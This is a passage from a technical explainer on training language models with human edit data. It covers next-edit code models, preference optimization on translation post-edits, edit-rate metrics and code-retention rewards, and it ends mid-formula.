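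GitHub first trained its next-edit model on the company's own pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model often suggested nothing and tended not to edit unfinished code or the line the user was typing. It performed worse than a general language model without this training.

GitHub says pull requests were not enough because they contain only the final state of the code, don't record the order of the changes, leave out abandoned attempts, and include almost no examples where the right decision is to change nothing. The lack of such examples should, if anything, make a model edit too often. The caution more likely came from the missing intermediate states, since a model trained only on finished code has not seen half-written lines.

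GitHub then recorded staff volunteers as they edited code. Fine-tuning on these sessions produced its first model to outperform the general ones, and a smaller set of high-quality edits worked better than a larger, less carefully selected one. GitHub later added reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading the suggestions. This let GitHub define what makes a suggestion bad, which examples of good edits could not do, and train on code where the correct next edit was unknown.

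Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group also trained their system on recorded editing sessions. One model predicts where the next edit will be, and another writes it. Each training example consists of the code at one moment, the earlier edits and the edit that came next. But programmers often finish one task and start an unrelated one, and nobody could predict that switch from the earlier edits. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model check whether each next edit followed from the earlier ones. If it didn't, they kept the example but replaced that edit with an instruction to leave the code unchanged.

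In HelpSteer3, editors only received answers that needed work, so leaving the text unchanged was a failure. A next-edit model, however, runs many times a minute, and most of the time a suggestion would only interrupt the user. After users complained about too many suggestions, GitHub added more training examples in which the right answer was no edit. Its May release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions than the previous version, and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2%. If both figures are relative changes and the rate is per suggestion shown, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

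In tests, the Ant Group system predicted the right place for the next edit 75.6% of the time and reproduced the programmer's exact edit 27.7% of the time. The more than 20,000 developers who have it accept 43.4% of its suggested edits. This rate may be higher than the exact-match rate partly because developers accept edits that differ from the ones they would have written, but the test and live figures also come from different code.

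## Treating the edited text as better than the original

Each draft and its edited version can also form a preference pair, with the edited version as the better answer. Collecting preference pairs normally takes more people. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), another Nvidia dataset, 17 models wrote the answers, three to five annotators judged each pair independently, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most.

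### Preference by construction

Berger and colleagues argue that an edited text is preferred to its draft by construction. The post-editor writes it to improve on the draft, so nobody has to compare the two afterwards.

Treating the edited text as better than the original is attractive because people are often inconsistent when they compare texts. Berger and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler in which annotators agreed less when ranking pairs of translations than when rating translations on a five-point scale. One translation may be more fluent and the other more faithful, and annotators weigh those qualities differently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*,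 CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators compare the same 100 pairs of long answers, and their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Editing produces a preference label without anyone having to compare the two texts, but it guarantees only that the editor meant to improve the original. The label depends on one person's work, which usually nobody checks. The bad edits in HelpSteer3 show that an edit can fail to improve the text.

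People who are asked to edit may also change text that was fine. In *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), annotators either corrected machine translations or only marked the wrong words. They left 26.2% of sentences untouched when marking but 0.29% when correcting, and they changed more than twice as many words as they marked. Some of those corrections are probably matters of taste, yet each one produces a pair in which the draft counts as worse. The setting seems to matter, since Microsoft's post-editors left more than half of the Russian drafts unchanged in Berger and colleagues' data.

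### A test on German and Russian post-edits

Berger and colleagues tested the idea on their German and Russian records. An unedited record can't serve as a preference pair because its two texts are identical and cancel in the loss. That leaves 6,552 German pairs and 4,027 Russian pairs.

Instead of DPO they used a close relative, identity preference optimization (IPO). The DPO loss keeps falling as the probabilities of the two texts move apart, however far they have already moved. IPO aims for a fixed gap:

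$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

They chose it because the edited text is always labeled as better, whereas human judges sometimes disagree about a pair, which keeps the model from preferring one text too strongly. In practice the limit hardly mattered, because the target gap is 5 with $\beta = 0.1$ and the average gap stayed well below 1 in all of their models.

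They trained Tower-Base in five ways: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the post-edits, IPO on the pairs, both losses added together, and SFT followed by either IPO or the combined loss. The table gives the XCOMET score of each model's translations and the share of edited test pairs in which the model assigned the post-edit a higher probability per token than the draft.

| Training | XCOMET, German | XCOMET, Russian | Post-edit more probable, German | Post-edit more probable, Russian |
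|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 85.5 | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| SFT | 95.6 | 95.3 | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| IPO | 95.9 | 89.7 | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| SFT and IPO combined | 95.7 | 95.6 | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| SFT, then IPO | 95.9 | 95.6 | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| SFT, then the combined loss | 95.9 | 95.9 | 69.3% | 68.4% |

SFT followed by the combined loss did best in both languages. The resulting model also scored higher than the human post-edits, which SFT alone had only matched. The gains over SFT are small, at 0.3 and 0.6 points, but statistically significant, and a second scoring network, MetricX, also rated the two-stage models higher. The evaluation used only automatic scores, so it doesn't establish whether a reader would notice the difference.

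After preference training, even the best German model still assigned a higher probability to the draft than to the edited version in about 30% of the test pairs and about a third of the pairs it had trained on.

### Why the order of training matters

Doing SFT first helps because a preference loss only rewards making the edited text more probable relative to the original, which can happen while both become less probable. In the earlier example, doubling the probability of the edited email and halving that of the draft gives exactly the same DPO loss as halving the probability of the edited email and cutting that of the draft to an eighth.

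*Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains why training can drift in this direction. The loss depends on logarithms, which change fastest near zero, so the push on the rejected text grows stronger as that text becomes less probable. If its probability approaches zero, the loss becomes very small almost regardless of the preferred text's probability.

IPO alone had a similar effect with German, making both the drafts and the post-edits less probable. Berger and colleagues suggest that lowering a draft's probability also lowers that of the nearly identical post-edit, or that the model can only widen the gap between the two by moving probability to other translations. IPO alone still scored about as well on German as the two-stage methods, because Tower-Base could already translate into German and its other translations were good.

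IPO failed in Russian. Tower-Base often didn't translate the sentence, so the draft and the post-edit were both unlikely outputs. Before training, the model gave the tokens of a Russian post-edit a typical probability of about 0.33, compared with 0.60 in German. IPO changed the likelihood ranking of the two texts more often than SFT did, but neither text became likely enough for the model to write it. The IPO model scored 72.9 and the SFT model 93.6 on a larger version of XCOMET, which penalises failures to translate more heavily. The unedited records also provided no training signal for IPO, whereas SFT could use them as ordinary translation examples.

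SFT moves good answers into the range a model might produce, and preference training reorders the answers within that range. SFT alone had also made the drafts more probable. In the German two-stage models, the post-edits became more probable than in the original model, while the probability of the drafts stayed near its original level or fell below it.

In their 2025 study of SAP's terminology, Berger and colleagues again needed SFT on whole sentences, because training on the terms alone lowered general quality. Combining SFT with a preference loss on the terms raised term accuracy by 1.9 percentage points without that drop.

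### Edited pairs against ranked pairs

None of these translation experiments compares edited pairs with ordinary ones, but CH-Wang and colleagues came closer. They had Llama 3.1 8B write two answers to each question about a document. Annotators chose the better answer, marked the passages they disliked in each, and gave reasons. The same model then rewrote those passages. This produced two kinds of training pair, one made of the two ranked answers and the other of an original answer and its rewrite.

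One model was trained on 277 ranked pairs and another on 277 pairs made from rewrites, and people compared their answers. The first had an Elo rating of 1465 and the second 1612, which means people would prefer the second model's answer about 70% of the time. The human comparison was small and its margins of error are wide, but an automatic judge made far more comparisons and found a larger gap, 1376 to 1617. Marking the passages took annotators only 9% longer than choosing an answer.

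The result supports pairing a text with its improved version, but it only indirectly supports using human edits, since people supplied the criticism and a model did the rewriting. It also doesn't show whether the contrast with the draft helped or the rewrites were simply better answers. In experiments that varied one side of the pair at a time, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the trained model's quality depended largely on the quality of the preferred answer, while the quality of the rejected answer had no consistent effect. That would suggest an edited pair is valuable mainly for $y'$. But when CH-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the rewrites alone, it scored 1377, no better than the 1383 it had scored without training. With so few examples, at least, the model needed the comparison to learn from the better text.

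### Edits of an older model's drafts

Even a correct preference for $y'$ over $y$ can be of little use, because $y'$ may be no better than what the model would write today. Dhaipule and colleagues describe this situation at Amazon, where the post-edits correct an older system. Those post-edits were closer to the old system's draft than to the new model's translation in 55.3% of segments, and closer to the new model's in 23.7%.

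DPO did not improve results on this data. The share of segments that passed all seven quality checks fell by 0.4 percentage points for English–Hindi and by 0.2 for English–Turkish. This fits the German results, where preference training helped a model whose own translations were still worse than the post-edits.

The Amazon researchers got more out of the same pairs with a loss of their own. Leaving out one component, it is

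$$\sigma(r_{y'}) - \sigma(r_{y'} - r_y) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi(y_b \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $r_y = \beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, $r_{y'}$ is defined the same way, and $y_b$ is the translation the new model produced before training. The first term lowers the post-edit's probability, and the second lowers the draft's further. The last term applies only if the model becomes less likely to produce $y_b$. The component omitted from the formula limits how much the probabilities can shift at each token.

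In Hindi, none of these ingredients alone raised the pass rate by more than 0.6 points. The downward push and the protection of the model's own translation together raised it by 7.4 points, about half the gain from the full method. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found that the full method raised the pass rate by 13.8 points. However, fewer translations passed the accuracy check, mostly because some words were left in English. The method is also the wrong choice when the post-edits are better than the model's output in every respect, because it trains the model to avoid both texts.

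### Three-level rankings in Llama 3

Meta obtained its rankings of edited, chosen and rejected answers for Llama 3 by having annotators edit drafts from its latest models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the chosen and rejected answers came from different models, and annotators rated how strongly they preferred the chosen one on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better".

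One judgement and one edit produce three preference pairs. The annotator judged the chosen answer better than the rejected one, and the edited answer is better than the chosen one by construction. It follows that the edited answer is better than the rejected one, although nobody compared them. Editing also addresses a weakness of ordinary ranking, in which the better of two poor answers still counts as preferred.

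Meta trained its reward model on all three answers at once, placing them after the prompt in random order. For DPO, it added an SFT loss on the preferred answer with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop that answer from becoming less probable. Berger and colleagues' combined loss uses the same remedy. Meta also discarded examples whose answers were too similar, which may have removed many lightly edited ones. Its statistics on the preference data don't include the number of edited answers, so outsiders can't tell how much the editing contributed.

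### Edited answers in later models and datasets

Since then, few developers have disclosed that they train on human-edited answers. The clearest account is *Command A* (2025), which describes Cohere's model for businesses. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt. If one was better but fell short of the highest rating, they rewrote it. Cohere used the rewrites as targets for SFT and as the best answers in preference pairs. It trained both the language model and the reward model on those pairs.

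*Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the translation company Unbabel. The researchers ranked linguists' post-edits of output from an earlier model, Tower v2, above the original output, citing Llama 3 and the 2024 study of German and Russian as precedents. They mixed these pairs with direct human comparisons and a larger set of automatically ranked answers. DPO improved translation little or not at all over SFT, so they switched to weighted preference optimization, a variant that gives more weight to texts the current model is likely to write. That stage of training improved translation substantially, but they did not measure the contribution of the post-edits separately.

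The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model that handles images and text, is less explicit. Annotators ranked several answers and also picked the one that would need the least editing. The stated purpose was to make up for the limited variety of the model's answers, which implies that someone then edited the chosen answer.

The same report warns against making preference pairs by inserting errors into good answers, because a reward model tends to learn the pattern of the changes instead of what makes an answer good. Human edits carry a similar risk. If editors usually shorten drafts, a reward model can predict most of their preferences by scoring shorter texts higher.

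Disclosures from 2026 are even scarcer. Amazon's work on older post-edits is a research paper, and Cohere trained its 2026 translation model on corrections made by other models.

Open datasets of human-edited answers are also rare outside translation. HelpSteer3 contains some pairs that rank an edited answer above its draft, but Wang and colleagues used them to train an editing model, not the model that writes the drafts. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) used LAMP, a dataset of model-written passages that professional writers edited, to train a reward model for writing quality. The reward model then chose among several automatic edits of a text. Experts ranked its choices best on average for fiction, non-fiction and marketing, with drafts from either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. Their preference was clearest for fiction and for GPT-4o's drafts, which the paper attributes to training data that was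 mostly fiction and contained nothing written by Llama.

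## Treating the amount of editing as a measure of quality

A preference pair shows which text the editor wanted but not how much editing it took, which can be measured by counting the changes. People edit because a draft falls short, so the less they change, the better the draft presumably was. The count can be computed from the two stored texts, without ratings. It also covers unedited drafts, which can't form a preference pair but have a count of zero. Gao and colleagues make the sum of these counts the quantity that a writing assistant should minimize. Each edited draft then serves as both training data and a test of the assistant.

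### Translation edit rate

The standard measure comes from translation. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, start from one or more reference translations that people wrote beforehand. They define the translation edit rate (TER) as

$$\text{TER} = \frac{\text{smallest number of edits that turns the output into one of the references}}{\text{average number of words in the references}}$$

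TER adds the shift, which moves a run of adjacent words to another place, to the three operations of ordinary edit distance. A shift counts as one edit regardless of how many words move or how far, a weighting that Snover and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. Punctuation marks count as words, and incorrect capitalization counts as an edit.

Finding the true minimum number of edits takes too much computation when shifts are allowed, so the program approximates it. It finds the shift that most reduces the ordinary edit distance between the two texts, applies it, and repeats until no shift reduces the distance further. The total is the number of shifts plus the remaining edit distance.

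The change to the meeting email involves no shift, so it still counts as four edits. The edited text has eight words and two full stops, so the score is 4/10, or 0.40. Swapping the draft's two sentences took ten operations without shifts, but TER counts it as one edit, which gives a score of 1/13, or 0.08.

TER overstates the errors, because a good translation can differ from every reference. In one example, a fluent translation lacks only the word "American" but scores 31%, mainly because it starts with "this week" and has "the Saudis" where the reference has "Saudi Arabia". Human-targeted TER (HTER) removes most of these harmless differences. An editor corrects the machine's output until it is fluent and means the same as the references, and HTER counts the edits between the output and the corrected version. In the 2006 experiment, this lowered the average from 49.6 edits per 100 words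 to 33.5. Snover and colleagues divided by the length of the original references, because editors could otherwise lower the score by writing long corrections. Later studies usually divide by the length of the corrected version.

### Agreement with human judges

Snover and colleagues tested HTER on two systems' English translations of 100 Arabic sentences, 200 translations in all. Two judges had rated each translation for fluency and for how much of the meaning it conveyed. HTER had a correlation of 0.63 with the judges' average rating, compared with 0.54 for TER with four references and 0.39 for BLEU with the same references. The two judges' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.48.

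Snover and colleagues conclude from this that people who evaluate translations should correct them instead of rating them. The comparison slightly favors HTER, because an average of two judges is more reliable than either judge alone. HTER reached 0.51 and 0.58 against each judge separately, a much smaller lead over 0.48.

Snover and colleagues also coached their editors to find the smallest sufficient correction, which took three to seven minutes per sentence, and had other editors check the results. They warn that people who edit without trying to keep the changes small produce much higher scores. Someone correcting their own email has had no such coaching, so the size of their edit is not HTER in the original sense.

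### Time, keystrokes and thought

The amount of editing can also serve as an estimate of the work needed to fix a draft, which researchers can check against the time editors take. In *Machine Translatability and Post-Editing Effort*, O'Brien (2004) describes three kinds of post-editing effort distinguished by the translation researcher Krings. Temporal effort is the time the editor takes. Technical effort is the deleting, inserting and reordering of text. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to notice a fault and decide how to fix it. HTER measures only technical effort, and only roughly, because it leaves out anything the editor typed and then removed.

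Nobody can observe cognitive effort directly. Krings asked post-editors to think aloud, but this slowed them by almost a third and changed how they edited. O'Brien therefore recorded pauses in editing instead.

In *Estimating post-editing effort*, Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019) tested how closely these measures follow editing time. Five professional translators corrected the same 1,047 English–Spanish segments while software logged their time and keystrokes. The middle column of the table gives the correlation between each measure and time per word, using averages over all five translators. The last column shows how well one translator's figures predicted the average time of the other four. The ratings came from crowd workers, who judged how much of the meaning each translation conveyed.

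| Measure | Correlation with editing time | Correlation with the other translators' time |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes per character | 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| HTER | 0.69 | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| Crowd workers' ratings | 0.52 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| BLEU against an independent translation | 0.33 | not reported |
| Editing time itself | 1 | 0.58 to 0.63 |

HTER is a fairly good guide to how long editing took the people whose edits it counts. It is less useful for predicting how long somebody else would need, and beat the crowd ratings at this for only three of the five translators. But even one translator's own time predicted the others' time at only about 0.6, so no measure could have done much better.

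A serious error, like the wrong day in the meeting email, can also take little work to fix. In an example from Scarton and colleagues, a translation recommends a product instead of warning against it, and inserting "not" repairs it. By comparison, a clumsy but understandable sentence about battery life takes at least five edits.

*Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) compares machine translations with their post-edits using several automatic measures. The measures' scores correlated most strongly with technical effort, moderately with time, more weakly with the number of pauses, and not at all with the length of the pauses.

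Recent timed studies also find that edits account for only part of the editing time. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) collected 17,367 corrections of English sentences from eight professional editors, who started from either the original sentence or a grammar tool's revision of it. They used the number and types of edits and the sentence length to predict editing time. The best correlation was 0.565, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. The predictions were off by 16 to 19 seconds on average, for tasks that took about half a minute. Rewording affected time the most, followed by punctuation, and spelling had much less effect. Editors also spent considerable time deciding whether a sentence needed correcting. When they decide it doesn't, the edit count is zero and doesn't reflect that time.

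In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) timed 24 professional translators as they post-edited the same English texts, with 12 translators working into Italian and 12 into Dutch. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it included the identity of the translator and the segment, and 41% when it did not.

### Differences between editors

The amount of editing also varies with the editor and the software. In the same experiment, some translators saw highlights on words that might be wrong. Without highlights, the Italian translators changed about 5% of the text and the Dutch translators 14%. With highlights, the Italian figure rose to between 12% and 16%, and the Dutch figure fell to between 9% and 11%. The drafts in each language were the same in every condition. Only three translators per language worked under each condition, so individual habits may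 explain some of the difference.

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who corrected French translations of research abstracts about language technology. The first group was 16 researchers in that field, whom the organizers encouraged to work on their own abstracts, and the second was four people from translation and linguistics. The table gives the average number of edits per 100 words.

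| System | Researchers | Translators and linguists |
|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 13.8 | 7.1 |
| Systran | 19.7 | 8.5 |
| eTranslation | 24.4 | 10.6 |

The systems rank in the same order by the translators' edits as by the researchers', which suggests that edit counts can be used to compare systems if the same people do the editing. The comparison fails when different groups edit each system's output, since the translators made fewer edits to the output of eTranslation, the weakest system, than the researchers made to DeepL's.

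The translators' low counts partly reflect errors they missed. In the 24 drafts that both groups corrected, the translators left 131 errors and the researchers left 68. The drafts averaged 62 out of 100 for quality, the translators' versions 78 and the researchers' versions 87. However, some of the researchers' extra edits didn't fix errors, since they replaced one correct wording with another 99 times, compared with 49 times for the translators.

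A developer who pools edit counts can easily mistake a difference between editors for a difference between drafts. *APEX-VW* (Escribe, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) contains Spanish translations of British health service documents, with corrections by two professional linguists. One linguist made 6 to 10 edits per 100 words and the other made 34 to 55. The first worked only on output from DeepL and ModernMT, the second only on output from Language Weaver and an OpenAI system, and each document went to only one linguist. The difference could therefore come from the quality of the systems, the habits of the linguists, or both, and Escribe and colleagues warn against using the counts to rank the systems.

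Their data also shows that one decision can produce many edits. A document about "virtual wards", which provide hospital care at home, uses the term 35 times. ModernMT usually translated it as *sala virtual*, but the linguists wanted *unidad de hospitalización virtual*, which takes three edits each time. Changing it throughout the document would take about 105 edits.

### Quality estimation

HTER can be calculated only after someone has corrected a draft. For new drafts, a developer can train a model on past post-editing jobs to predict HTER from the source text and the draft alone. Translation researchers call this quality estimation. According to Scarton and colleagues, teams in WMT's yearly quality estimation competition first predicted how much effort post-editors thought a translation would need, and later predicted actual editing time and HTER.

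A translation agency can use such predictions to budget a job, send easy segments to less experienced translators and have the hardest ones translated from scratch, which can save time. In O'Brien's study of English–German software documentation, 8 of the first 40 sentences took longer to post-edit than to translate.

According to Sarti and colleagues, the translation industry now widely uses quality estimation to sort machine translations. But the best models, such as the COMET family, learn mostly from human quality judgments rather than edit counts. Critics of HTER had argued that averaged ratings of meaning are more reliable. Scarton and colleagues replied that the right measure depends on the purpose, and that edits are the better measure for post-editing.

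Post-edits can also show where a draft is likely to need work. Sarti and colleagues had three translators per language correct the drafts, then highlighted the passages that at least two of them had changed. Other translators who saw these highlights while editing the same drafts were not consistently faster than those who saw none.

### Training a model to lower the edit cost

Misra and colleagues extend the same kind of prediction to writing in general. They define the cost of a draft as the average edit distance over all the texts a user might turn it into:

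$$c(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim q(\cdot \mid x, y)}\big[\Delta(y, y')\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the edit distance and $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the user turns draft $y$ into $y'$. A record contains only one edit of each draft, so the developer estimates the average with a second model $f$, choosing the one with the smallest squared error over the $n$ records:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i, y_i) - \Delta(y_i, y'_i)\big)^2$$

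Suppose two users receive the draft about the meeting. One makes the four edits, which amount to 0.36 of the draft's length, and the other sends it unchanged. The prediction that minimizes squared error is 0.18, the average of 0.36 and 0, whether the second user liked the draft or was in a hurry.

The developer then trains the writing model with the reinforcement learning objective from the first section, using $-\bar f(x, y)$ as the reward. Like a reward model, $\hat f$ is unreliable for drafts unlike its training data, so the developer uses a cautious version, $\bar f$, which is the largest amount of editing that any model consistent with the records would predict for a draft.

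Misra and colleagues prove a bound on how many records this method needs. But they say $\bar f$ is generally impractical to compute, and they left the method out of their experiments because it was hard to implement. So training a writing model against a learned edit cost is still mostly a proposal, while evaluating translation systems by HTER is routine.

They did test a simpler use of the cost, which is to choose between finished models. They trained one model with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO and one with both losses combined. Over 200 new drafts, a program then kept picking the model with the lowest value of

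$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where $C$ is the total edit cost of that model's drafts so far, $N$ is the number of those drafts, $t$ is the number of the current draft and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term is the model's average cost. The second gives an advantage to models with few drafts so far, so that one unlucky draft doesn't rule a model out.

For summaries, with simulated users who enforced all their preferences, the three models had average edit costs of 0.54, 1.08 and 0.21 when each was used alone. Choosing among them based on the edits received so far gave 0.28, close to the best. For emails, the models differed less, at 0.42, 0.34 and 0.34, and choosing among them gave 0.42, no better than the worst. Trying out the weaker models uses up drafts, which is worthwhile only if the models differ a lot. Because the users were simulated, these results don't show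 whether a lower edit cost would save a person time.

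## Acceptance and retention of AI-written code as a reward

A code assistant runs inside the programmer's editor, so it can log what happens to its suggestions without asking anyone. Acceptance is whether the programmer takes a suggestion, and retention is how much of it remains later. Both are rough measures of how much the programmer edits the model's draft. Rejecting a suggestion discards the whole draft, while keeping it unchanged means an edit distance of zero.

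Most published training methods for code completion don't use such logs. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes rewards that mostly depend on reference code, meaning the code a programmer had already written there. One method trains a model to predict how similar a suggestion is to the reference. Running tests is seldom possible because a suggestion is often only a fragment of a program. Reference code has the same weakness as an independent translation, since a good suggestion can differ from it in many places. Training on how users respond to suggestions requires an editor with many users, so the main accounts come from companies such as Cursor and GitHub, which tend to publish percentage changes without the underlying numbers.

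### What coding tools record

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) describes the early measures for GitHub's assistant, Copilot. The software logged each moment when a suggestion might be appropriate, whether it showed one, and whether the user accepted it. It checked the accepted text again at intervals from 30 seconds to 10 minutes, and counted a suggestion as "mostly unchanged" if the edits since acceptance came to less than 33%. The table gives averages for 2,047 users over four weeks in early 2022.

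| Event | Average per user | Share of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity to suggest something | 13,085 | |
| Suggestion shown | 1,872 | |
| Suggestion accepted | 504 | 100% |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 65% |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 48% |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds | 434 | 86% |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 | 76% |

These users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. Ten minutes later, just under half of the accepted suggestions were intact, and more than a quarter had changed only slightly.

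Ziegler and colleagues also asked users how productive they felt with Copilot. The acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with the answers, higher than any other measure. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of zero. This surprised the researchers, who had expected that accepting code and then deleting it would waste time. Their explanation is that a suggestion can be useful as a template to tinker with, perhaps more so than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. But a correlation of 0.24 is weak, and developers may feel more productive than they are. The researchers cite an experiment in which developers liked Copilot but didn't finish their tasks measurably faster.

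Later measures give more credit for longer suggestions. *Mellum* (2025), which describes a JetBrains completion model, reports the acceptance rate and also the share of all code written in the editor that came from completion.

Companies have also had to adapt their measures to coding agents, which read files, edit them and run commands on their own to complete a task. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe Cursor's "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message for signs of whether the agent succeeded. Moving on to another feature suggests that it did, while pasting an error report suggests that it didn't.

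### How much of an agent's code survives

Programmers save finished changes to a project's history in units called commits, which makes the commit a natural point at which to measure retention. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected agent sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that logs the sessions and links them to commits. The researchers replayed every file edit the agent had made, labeled each line it had introduced, and checked which of those lines appeared in the commit.

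The first release of the data, in April 2026, had 6,000 sessions, and 44% of the lines that agents wrote survived into a commit. By September, the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions and the figure was 59.4%. Agents may have improved in those months, but the sample also changed. The number of projects rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

Users deleted 29.8% of the agents' lines before committing. The agents themselves rewrote another 8.1%, typically because the user had objected to the first version. Users overwrote less than 3% by hand, so people who work with agents seem to correct them mostly by deleting code or sending another message. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back in about half of all turns. The usual edit record, a draft paired with a person's own corrected version, is therefore rare in this setting.

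The survival rate has errors in both directions. The tool doesn't save sessions in which the user abandons everything the agent wrote, which makes the rate too high. The method also counts a deleted line as lost even if the user moved it to another file or rewrote it in a different form, so the rate can be too low. The second error appears to be small. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the code did not come back in any form.

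High retention can also mean that nobody looked closely. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, often called vibe coding, 65.0% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where a person and the agent both wrote part of the code. But an automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in the shared ones and 0.12 where people wrote everything. Baumann and colleagues say the higher survival rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. Given the scanner's results, better code is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A model trained to maximize retention would be fully rewarded for code with a vulnerability that the user missed.

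### How developers edit accepted suggestions

Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, reconstructed what happened to 5,831 suggestions between acceptance and the final version, which survival rates don't show. Their dataset, DECODE, comes from a VS Code extension that saved the current file whenever the programmer paused for a second. They compared successive versions to get 53,614 pairs of code before and after an edit, from 1,141 developers. The suggestions came from 20 language models of 2024 and early 2025.

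Developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits deleted the whole suggestion. Most of the editing happened in those 15 minutes. By the end, developers had usually either kept nearly all of the suggested text or deleted it. In 36% of cases, the developer's own additions made up less than 5% of the final code.

The researchers' data cleaning probably makes this split look sharper than it was. To avoid counting unrelated code, they dropped versions that no longer resembled the original suggestion, but they kept complete removals. If a developer gradually rewrote most of a suggestion, its recorded history may stop at the last version that still resembled the original.

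Liang and colleagues identified four types of edit by reading a sample and then had a language model sort the rest.

| Type of edit | Share of edited versions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what the code does | 56% | Adding a method or changing the logic |
| Improving quality | 14% | Fixing a syntax error or adding a comment |
| Customizing | 10% | Renaming a variable or changing a printed message |
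| Removing the suggestion | 9% | Deleting it or turning it into a comment |

The mix of edits hardly differed between models. Renaming a variable lowers retention, even if the suggestion was right apart from the name. Adding a missing method below the suggestion doesn't lower it, because the suggested text is still there.

Developers sometimes tried to adapt a suggestion before giving up on it. When their first edit customized the code, their next edit removed the suggestion 23% of the time, more often than after other kinds of first edit. An assistant that understood the first edit could perhaps have completed the adaptation. To test this, Liang and colleagues gave language models the original suggestion and the code after the first edit, and asked them to write the final version.

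DECODE has no tests to run, so predictions on the real edits could be scored only by their similarity to the developer's final text. The paper therefore adds 15 small problems, with answers graded from 0 for undoing the developer's edit to 1 for completing it correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.71 and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 0.69. Among the large general models, 71% of errors undid the developer's edit and went back to the original suggestion. In one problem, the developer had begun to add a comment inside a loop, and DeepSeek-v3.2 removed the comment and rewrote the loop.

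Small models fine-tuned on DECODE reached at most 0.53. They changed an average of 1.5 lines that should have stayed the same, compared with 3.5 for the large models, but they often failed to make any changes beyond the developer's first edit. Fine-tuning brought their answers much closer to the correct text when the edit customized the code or improved its quality, but hardly helped when the edit changed what the code did, which is the most common type in practice. Fifteen problems are too few to rank the models precisely, but the result suggests that a single edit is hard to interpret even for a model that can see both versions of the code, and a retention score contains much less information than those two versions.

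### Learning when to suggest nothing

The clearest example of training on acceptance is Cursor's Tab, another model that predicts the next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Sometimes the code written so far doesn't contain enough information for any model to predict what comes next.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe two ways to keep a model quiet at such moments. A separate model can predict whether the user would accept the suggestion and hide it if the chance is low. According to an analysis from 2022, Copilot had such a filter, a simple statistical model with 11 inputs that hid suggestions with a score below 15%. Cursor chose to train the Tab model itself, with a reward that makes silence the best choice when acceptance is unlikely. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing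 nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only if $p$ is above 0.25. At a 40% chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns an average reward of 0.15, while at 10% it loses 0.15, so showing nothing is better. Changing the two rewards moves the threshold. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

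The model learns from this reward by a policy gradient method. If $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model does (a particular suggestion or none) and $R$ is the reward, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest is

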